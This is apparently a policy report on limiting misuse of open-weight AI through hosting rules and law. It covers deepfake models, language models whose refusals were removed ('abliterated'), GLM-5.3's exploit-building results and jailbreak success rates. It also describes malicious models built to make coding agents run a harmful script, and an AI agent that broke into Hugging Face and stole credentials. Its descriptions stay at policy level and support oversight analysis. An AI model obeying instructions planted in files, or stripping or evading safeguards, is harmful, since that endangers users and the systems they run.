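Some users wrote that they had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 because it could not make sexual images. They could return to the first version, and in July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL. A larger share of the models built on SDXL were sexual than for either predecessor. The filter made Stable Diffusion 2 less useful for abuse, but there is no sign that it reduced abuse overall. It would probably have achieved more if Stable Diffusion 2 had been much better than the first version in other ways, or if SDXL had kept the filter.

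Kamachee and colleagues argue that controls can still help after one capable model is public, because many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and even an imperfect obstacle will stop some of them. They therefore want hubs to search for and remove models designed to make sexual deepfakes. Their evidence that obstacles work comes mainly from film and music piracy, where one study found that hiding illegal links increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. Deepfakes have no legal substitute, so the effect on them could be smaller.

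## Can hosting rules limit language models whose safeguards have been removed?

Developers usually train language models to decline harmful requests, such as requests to write ransomware. This training is stored in the model's weights, so anyone with a copy can alter them until the model stops declining. People who do this call the result "uncensored" or "abliterated". Unlike an adapter made to generate images of a particular actress, the altered model doesn't target a specific person, and it will help a crime novelist as well as a blackmailer.

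*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested a selection of models with unsafe requests about election disinformation, crime and ways to evade regulators. Ordinary versions complied with 18.8% of the requests, and altered versions with 74.1% on average. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) complied as often as others with 70 billion.

### What Hugging Face removed and what it left up

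In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", according to the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model whose refusals have been removed isn't necessarily designed for either purpose.

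In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader kept another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, and users only had to accept some conditions to download it. In the uploader's own tests, that version refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. If it objected to the name, uploaders can satisfy it by choosing a milder one. But the name can't be the whole explanation, because Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative still online in November whose makers described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on ransomware.

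Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, says the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". He also claims most demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taipei report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

Defenders sometimes need a model that will discuss attacks. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused a team's security requests. It also reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 when closed models failed to help it respond to an accidental attack from OpenAI. Hugging Face apparently used the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, so this example supports open weights more than it supports copies with their safeguards removed.

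Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, but he objects to the scale of distribution. A determined criminal could remove the refusals in private, but a public hub gives the finished model to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for removing refusals, wants a compromise that lets people customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

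Woodward's distinction matters less as private alteration gets easier. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research company 10a Labs (2026) found that the number of original altered models published each month rose from about 89 before Weidmann's tool appeared in late 2025 to about 338 afterwards. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Makers are still a tiny group compared with the people who download their work, so the hub seems to widen access considerably.

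### What GLM-5.3 can do

The most serious worry is that these models can turn software flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in August 2026. The tests compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

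GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*. On a separate set of 100 tasks, in which the model had to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero. So did Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated as similar to GLM-5.2 in cyber ability. (CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre.)

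In another session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that could use them together to read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic's team spent about $4,400 on computing to alter a copy, which then refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. The team estimated that experienced people could do it for about $1,200. Altered versions were online within days of the model's release.

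In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got round the unaltered model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the technique. Only the technique that worked every time changed the weights. If a hub deleted every altered copy but kept the original, a patient attacker could therefore still get most of the capability. Deleting the altered copies would do more to stop people who ask once and give up, since the unaltered models in Sokhansanj's tests refused most unsafe requests.

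Vonk points out that Anthropic sells competing models and keeps its own weights private, so it profits if people conclude that open weights are dangerous. CAISI, which has no products to sell, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

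A hub would have to refuse GLM-5.3 itself to keep this capability off its site. Z.ai could then publish the weights elsewhere, and the hub's users would lose a model that many want for ordinary programming.

### Counting models and downloads

Three studies have counted the models on Hugging Face that don't refuse requests, and each defined these models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of known examples and used software to trace other models built from them.

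| Study | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models | Any model without adequate safeguards, even if it never had them |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories | Models whose names, tags or descriptions contain words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 repositories | Altered models, repackaged copies, merged models and training datasets published from January 2024 to March 2026 |

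The download figures need similar care. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each, but the one with over 19 million was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a widely used base model that its developer released without safeguards. Sokhansanj also warns that downloads measure distribution, not the number of users.

The counts are more useful for showing where a host could act. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and 24% of the people who altered models also made compressed copies.

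Deleting an original therefore achieves little while the repackaged versions stay up. Deleting the three biggest repackagers' copies would remove about half of the convenient versions, though anyone could make them again from the originals. The second-largest repackager, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. It's unclear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. Researchers could still test the effect of the removal by checking whether downloads of other accounts' copies of the same models then rose above their earlier trend.

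Lin and colleagues also found copies of 33% of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. Ollama, a program for running models at home, is another important channel. It has its own library and installs a model with one command.

### Evidence of actual crimes

There is little evidence linking downloaded models to actual crimes. The most direct comes from Lin and colleagues, who found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. The listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. These listings are good evidence that criminals are interested in the models, but not that anyone carried out an attack.

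The researchers also traced 52 web applications to models without safeguards. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The applications offered erotic role-play, uncensored chat and help with hacking. Some of the role-play people generated with such models involved children, and such content is a crime in some countries even when it is only text.

10a Labs examined 1,643 programs on GitHub that used uncensored models and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group, at 37%, was general chatbots. These figures don't fit Weidmann's claim that research accounts for most of the demand, but they aren't evidence that most users are criminals. Many people seem to want a chatbot that will write erotica or answer questions without lecturing them. Some of the 411 malicious programs may have no users.

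On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

A month is a short time, though, and investigators would struggle to identify the model if criminals had run it on their own machines. Some of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve Anthropic's Claude, partly because Anthropic could see what those customers were doing. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless. It also means nobody can yet estimate how many crimes a hosting rule would prevent.

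### How size limits who can run a model

Repackagers often compress a model so that each parameter takes four bits, or half a byte. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 4 gigabytes, and a 1-trillion-parameter model about 500. GLM-5.3 has a 700-billion-parameter base, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so it would take about 350 gigabytes. Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its file size.

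| Parameters | Size at four bits each | Download time at 100 megabits a second | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 minutes | A laptop |
| 700 billion | 350 GB | 8 hours | Several data-centre chips |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 11 hours | Several data-centre chips |

Most altered models are small or medium-sized. In the 10a Labs data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers. A hub can block people from downloading these models, but it can't stop them from running copies they already have at home.

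People who use the largest models usually have to rent hardware or pay someone else to run the model, so they deal with a company repeatedly. In defence of open weights, Lambert makes the related point that downloading them does not give someone the computing power and software needed to use the model well, as summarised in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*.

The obstacle is real, but overcoming it is not very expensive. Anthropic paid $4,400 for about 2,200 hours on one chip, or $2 an hour. At that price, renting a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour, or less than $400 a day. Wealthier hobbyists can buy a machine instead of renting, since Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for roughly $10,000.

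Smaller models are also improving. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk reports that the run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Hosts can't count on models with serious hacking ability staying too large to run at home for long.

### What companies that run models can refuse

A company that runs a model for its customers can limit their access as well as refuse requests. Two of the three techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 depend on access that Anthropic doesn't give to Claude's customers, and Claude resisted the third in testing. Some developers also choose their customers. Before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

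Other companies use the lack of refusals as a selling point. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including mainstream ones and several that it advertises as uncensored. It charges $0.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that customers send to one of its uncensored models. Venice.ai commissioned one uncensored model from a well-known maker of altered models and reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of that model on Hugging Face, so a commercial product also added to the free supply.

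At that price, a customer has little reason to install anything. If Hugging Face deleted every altered model, some of its users could move to a service like this one. That might still be an improvement if the company kept records that a court could order it to hand over.

Companies that rent out bare computers are less able to limit the use of altered models. Their terms generally forbid attacks on other people's systems, but the customer installs the software, and the company doesn't normally read what the customer types into it. The company can check a customer's identity and payment details, and it can act when a victim traces an attack to its network. These measures wouldn't reveal that a customer was using an altered model to write malicious code and launching the attack from somewhere else.

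### Peer-to-peer archives

Some people also keep archives of models on peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, where the leaked LLaMA spread. These archives are currently small. The Korean developer community PyTorchKR reported in December that one archive listed 33 items on 30 November 2026. The repositories that the archive listed as its sources were still on Hugging Face.

By comparison, 10a Labs counted more than 12,000 repositories on Hugging Face alone. But few people have reason to use the archive while Hugging Face offers the same files with faster downloads and a search box, so the archive's current size is a poor guide to how large it would become if Hugging Face removed those files.

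Large models would be harder to keep available through peer-to-peer sharing, because a file stays available only while somebody shares it, and far fewer volunteers will give up 350 gigabytes of disk space than 4. A ban by the main hubs might therefore make altered copies of the largest models hard to find, but not those of small models.

### Malware in "uncensored" models

People who download models from strangers also risk getting malware. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five rigged to attack their users, all advertised as uncensored. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a harmful script.

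The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The number of people infected was probably lower, because some downloads may have been automated and the uploader added the trigger for the Windows program only on 26 November. Earlier copies contained the program but did not start it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. KIberblick compared hashes and found that one of the harmful files was still available from Ollama that day, under another listing that showed 173 downloads (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). If the two sites had shared hashes, as Wang and colleagues suggest for banned image models, Ollama could have blocked the file automatically.

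Fear of malware could deter users, as distrust of surviving drug markets may have done after the Hansa operation, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Five malicious repositories among more than 6,500 altered models is fewer than one in a thousand, so a user who knew the odds would have little reason to stop. Users can also stick to publishers they know, such as the largest repackager, which has published 2,905 compressed copies of uncensored models and takes requests from the public.

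Removing well-known uploaders would make it harder to choose a safe file. People would have to rely on strangers, and criminals could offer infected files under the names of the removed models. Downloading would become riskier, mostly for beginners, since an expert can run a suspicious file on an isolated machine. But the malware would also infect some people who only wanted to write erotica, so a hub should not treat it as a useful deterrent.

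### Casual users, criminals and states

Hosting rules would do almost nothing to stop a state. An intelligence agency can save the original weights on the day of release, pay a few thousand dollars to remove the refusals and run the model on its own hardware. Some states could also use models that their own companies have never published.

Organised criminals can take the same steps, but they have more reason to care about cost and exposure. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy with its own access brokers, payment systems and markets for cyber-weapons. He argues that most of it doesn't depend on any single task, but that privately run AI agents could help with many tasks at once. Only one specialist in such an economy has to obtain a good altered model and sell access to it. Removing files from a hub would at most delay that specialist.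 Checks by companies that rent out computers or process payments are more likely to work, because the criminal service needs computing and payment processing every month.

Hosting rules could plausibly affect casual users, including beginners who want to try fraud or hacking but have no technical contacts. There is some indirect evidence that convenience matters to the people who build tools for these users. The number of new GitHub programs using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs found that this growth sped up in mid-2025 as Ollama's library matured, months before the surge in altered models. The instructions for 43% of the programs mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

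Interest in all kinds of AI programs was growing in those months, so Ollama may not have caused the rise. If it did, removing altered models from Ollama's library would inconvenience more beginners than removing the same number from Hugging Face. The benefit would still be modest, because most models a beginner can run on a laptop are much weaker than GLM-5.3.

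## What could the law require of hosts, and what would it cost?

Hosts voluntarily adopted most of the model controls described so far, sometimes under pressure from payment companies or journalists. Lawmakers can make such controls compulsory. By December 2026, the options under discussion ranged from requiring hosts to delete a file after a complaint to barring companies from using a model at all.

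| Option | Who must comply | Evidence that bears on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on notice | Hubs and other hosts | Copies of Civitai's deleted models survived elsewhere | Copies nobody reports, and new uploads |
| Checks before listing | Hubs and app stores | Simple searches found nudify apps that the stores had approved | Disguised tools and foreign hosts |
| Identity checks | Hosts of risky models | LLaMA leaked after Meta limited it to researchers | A copy from anyone who passed |
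| Bans on particular tools | Makers and suppliers of the tools | Visits to leading nudify sites held steady despite lawsuits | General image models and home training |
| Licences for hosting | Hubs, perhaps above a certain size | Gun licences seem to work better than checks on private sales | Foreign hubs and BitTorrent |
| Limits on business use | Companies that use or serve a model | No measured case | Private and criminal use |
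| Export controls | Developers, chip makers and companies that run models | The June 2026 order to Anthropic | Weights that are already public |

A law can make every large host in a country act at once, though it closes none of the routes in the last column. Blocking 19 pirate sites together achieved more than blocking one, so a law may achieve more than hubs have by acting alone.

### Notices, scans and identity checks

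The lightest duty is to remove something after a complaint. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires this for sexual images but not for the models that make them, so a victim can demand the removal of a picture while the adapter that made it stays online. The EU's broader Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report any illegal content, and a host that knowingly leaves such content up can lose its protection from liability. It also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything they store.

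Notices work only if somebody recognises the file. Most of the Hugging Face repositories that held archived Civitai models had no useful description, so the people those models depict would have little chance of finding the files. A law could require hosts to block exact copies of a removed file, so that one notice would cover those copies too, though an uploader can defeat this by changing the file slightly.

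A duty to remove models also encourages hosts to delete lawful ones, because ignoring a valid complaint may lead to a lawsuit, while deleting a lawful model usually only annoys the uploader. Lawmakers can reduce wrongful deletions with a right of appeal and penalties for false complaints, but handling appeals takes staff time that a small hub may not have.

Checks before listing would catch files that nobody reports, but even an accurate scanner makes many mistakes on a large hub. Suppose a hub has 3 million models, of which 10,000 are harmful, and its scanner catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The scanner would flag 9,000 harmful models and about 29,900 lawful ones, so more than three quarters of the flagged models would be lawful. A narrower duty would work much better. If the law covered only hosted image editors, the hub could test whether each one undresses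 a person in a photograph, as AI Forensics has done, and staff could review by hand any that do.

Identity checks suit models that are too risky to release to everyone but useful to some people. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, like restricted medical databases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of rules in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, proposes matching the degree of openness to the assessed risk. The survey found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to release openly, so a host would have no agreed way to tell which downloads need a check.

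As with LLaMA, a single verified user could still leak the file to everyone else, so identity checks suit hosted tools better than downloads.

### European bans on nudify tools

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to add a ban on nudify tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safeguards against such use, which matters because many nudify apps are disguised as ordinary photo editors.

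The ban probably does not reach a hub that only stores files. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which has further parts such as a user interface, and the ban applies to putting certain systems on the market or using them. An adapter on Civitai is a file that someone other than Civitai made, and it does nothing by itself. A Hugging Face Space that undresses people in images looks much more like a system, and the ban would most obviously apply to its maker. It is less clear whether the ban applies to Hugging Face, which runs the Space on its servers but did not build it.

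The ban could still affect hubs indirectly. If a tool is illegal in the EU, a complaint about it becomes a notice of illegal content under the Digital Services Act, and a host that does nothing takes a legal risk.

In December 2025 the UK government announced that it would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools, and in January 2026, during the row over Grok, it said it would do so through its Crime and Policing Bill. An offence aimed at tools designed for nudification fits a dedicated app or website well but fits a hub badly, because most of the models people use for nudification can do many other things, and a prosecutor would have to show what a particular file was designed for. The clearest exception is an adapter trained only to remove clothes.

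Neither approach deals with foreign operators. A site with no staff or bank account in Europe can ignore a fine, so European authorities would have to rely on app stores, search engines and payment companies to cut it off.

### Licences and free speech

A licence would let regulators set conditions before a host opens and withdraw permission if the host breaks them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses American precedents for licensing models, including aircraft certification and the staged approval of medicines. Those systems deal with a small number of expensive products, whereas Hugging Face gained roughly 300,000 models between August and November 2026, or about 3,000 a day. A regulator could therefore license the hub or a few powerful models but could not approve every upload.

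The Trump administration already runs what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. By mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered, so hosts could not screen uploads against it.

A licensing law in the United States would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone publishes. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which programmers use to express ideas to one another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

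Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech because they are models of expression. The government would then have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. A ban on one model with a proven ability to build cyberattacks might pass that test, but a rule against everything tagged "uncensored" almost certainly would not.

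In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible because lawmakers could act without waiting years for the courts to decide, and the law would be more likely to survive whichever way they ruled.

The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. A licensing office could meet these conditions for a handful of advanced models a year but would struggle to do so for thousands of adapters. The procedure would also do little once a file was public, as with the Liberator pistol.

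### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials then accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the company had copied an Anthropic model this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

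In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List. SiliconANGLE describes such a listing as an effective ban on unlicensed access to their models. But the list normally restricts what Americans may supply to a foreign company, so officials would have needed to interpret it broadly, or issue another rule, to stop Americans from downloading a file that the company gives away.

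Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, says Nvidia organized the letter, while the programmer Simon Willison credits Microsoft. Willison counted 235 signatories. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as well as several companies that a hosting law would regulate, such as Hugging Face, GitHub, Ollama and Venice. OpenAI and Google joined them within days.

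The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open models improve security, because defenders need tools as capable as the attackers' and because outsiders can find faults in a model they can inspect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

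Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

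Techdirt objected most strongly to the measure against distillation. It argued that if tests find dangerous abilities regardless of how a model got them, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back Anthropic's cheaper rivals. It also warned that mandatory tests could become paperwork that only large companies can afford, and said that openness has historically helped software developers fix flaws faster.

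Amodei's stated reason for acting against distillation is military competition with China, so the first objection doesn't rebut his argument, although Anthropic would clearly benefit. He would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which weakens the objection about cost. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because honest users install the fix when someone finds a flaw in an open program, while a person who misuses a model has good reason to keep the unfixed copy.

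Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that it could amount to regulatory capture. Among the letter's signatories, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on hosting them.

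Some people outside the industry reject both a ban and an exemption. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants the same mandatory safety tests for models from every country. An article in Tech Policy Press also calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. If a Chinese developer refused the tests, an American regulator would mainly have power over the companies that distribute or run the model in the United States.

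### What a ban would involve

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has pointed out that a state can stop companies from hosting or using a model even if individuals still download it. Large companies have lawyers, known addresses and a lot to lose, so most would obey. So the possibility of private downloads doesn't mean a ban would have no effect.

Whether the effect would be useful depends on which companies the ban covers. Amodei's objection is convincing for a ban on business use, which would stop a bank from using Kimi K3 to summarise documents but wouldn't stop a criminal from using it. A ban on hosting would also affect misusers. It would remove the model from Hugging Face and cloud companies' catalogues, so people without their own data-centre hardware would have to find the file, rent a server and set it up themselves. That might deter a beginner, but it would barely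 hinder a skilled criminal.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) raises three practical problems with banning open-weight models: what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

The first problem is deciding what counts as the banned model. If a ban covered only files from Alibaba, almost all the copies of Qwen in one popular format would remain legal, because other people made them. If it covered everything derived from Qwen, it would include thousands of projects by people with no connection to China. A Lawfare article on the June 2026 export controls mentions an open model built on Qwen that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published that month. Under the broader ban, an American hub might have to remove it.

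A legal requirement would be easiest to implement for exact copies on large American platforms, which could compare file hashes. Merged and retrained models are harder to identify because their makers can omit where the weights came from. Researchers can sometimes trace a model's ancestry from its weights, but hosts would need to do this reliably for millions of files.

An American ban could also affect other countries' sovereignty, because Hugging Face serves the whole world. A hospital in Kenya or a university in Brazil could lose access to a model. Those users could go to ModelScope, a Chinese hub, but that would make them more dependent on Chinese companies, which is the opposite of what the ban's American supporters want.

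It is therefore feasible to ban the hosting of a few named models, but not of open weights in general. Such a ban would still need a rule for derivatives, and it would be most effective against very large models, which few people can run at home.

China could restrict its models more effectively than the United States can. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such limits would leave existing copies in circulation but could stop developers from publishing better models.

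### Export controls

Export controls normally stop a product at the border, which is difficult for a file that anyone can download. An American rule on model weights, 4E091, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Commerce Department isn't enforcing it, according to a Tech Policy Press article on Anthropic's Mythos. Even with enforcement, the rule would stop applying once a developer published the weights, because published weights are exempt.

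*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is chips, because a developer needs many of them to train an advanced model and can't copy them. Two others are weights that a company has not yet published and access to a model on its owner's servers. The government tested controls on that access in June 2026.

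On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, inside or outside the United States. The department cited a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The department later eased the restriction.

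The order shows that a government can close a hosted service within hours, which no one has managed with a published file. It also shows how a rule about who may use a service becomes a general ban when the company can't check users' identities. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* similarly argues that export controls would require developers of open models to check who was downloading them, so access would no longer be open.

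Customers soon had an alternative. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. The Next Web reported that Z.ai's shares rose 33%. Z.ai must have built the model long before the order, but the order gave customers a reason to switch.

For hacking, GLM-5.2 was a much worse substitute, and Z.ai had nothing close to Mythos Preview until it released GLM-5.3 two months later. A control on the most capable hosted models may therefore delay misuse by a few months, while ordinary customers move to a rival immediately.

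Khawam's argument is easiest to apply to chips and unpublished weights. It offers hubs very little, because developers have usually published a model by the time hubs receive it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that miss their aims. It also argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to stop abuse, which fits the evidence on hosted tools.

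### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case for open access comes from Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July 2026. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

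Staff needed to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

A ban on business use of Chinese models would have stopped this work without hindering the attacker. This is a stronger argument against such bans than any in the open letter, because it concerns a real emergency. It is much less relevant to removing nudify tools or altered copies of models.

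Companies with closed models could also approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote on X that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and concluded that American models should face fewer limits on such tasks. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Advance approval would help a large company more than a small one that learns about the programme on the day of an attack. The victim would still have to send its secrets to an outside firm.

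### Who bears the costs

Researchers would lose the most from broad rules. People who study how refusals work need models that don't refuse, and people who build deepfake detectors need the generators. A university can probably pass an identity check, but an independent researcher or a student in another country may not. Lawmakers could exempt research, but they would have to say who decides what counts as research. GitHub's removal of the email server code in 2021 shows how easily a host can mistake defensive work for an attack.

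Rules that punish hosts for leaving material up also give private companies more power over speech. Hugging Face removed a singing imitation of Xi Jinping that could have served as political satire, and Civitai's ban, which payment companies had pressed for, covered harmless fan art. A court can review a government order, but an uploader who breaks a company's terms usually has nowhere to appeal. Vague laws make this worse because a host unsure what the law requires will remove anything doubtful.

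Compliance costs could also reduce the number of hosts. A company with thousands of staff can pay for scanners, lawyers and appeals, while a hub run by five people may shut down, or block users from the countries with the strictest laws. Fewer hosts would make the controls easier to enforce, but each remaining host's mistakes would affect more people.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest hub, for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, and most of the world's advanced AI already runs on Nvidia's chips. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year before the agreement and has called concentration of power "the biggest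 risk in AI".

Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open to everyone and to let developers choose their own hardware. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is still asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia could favour its own models without deleting a rival's, by ranking the rival's models lower in search results or making them slower to download, which few users would notice.

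The purchase could make controls on misuse better or worse. Nvidia can afford far more moderators than Hugging Face can, and it has more to lose from a scandal over fake nudes. But it earns money when people run open models, and it helped lead the campaign against restricting them. A law that relied on Hugging Face's judgement would soon rely on Nvidia's, so lawmakers would have good reason to require hosts to publish removal figures and offer an independent appeal.
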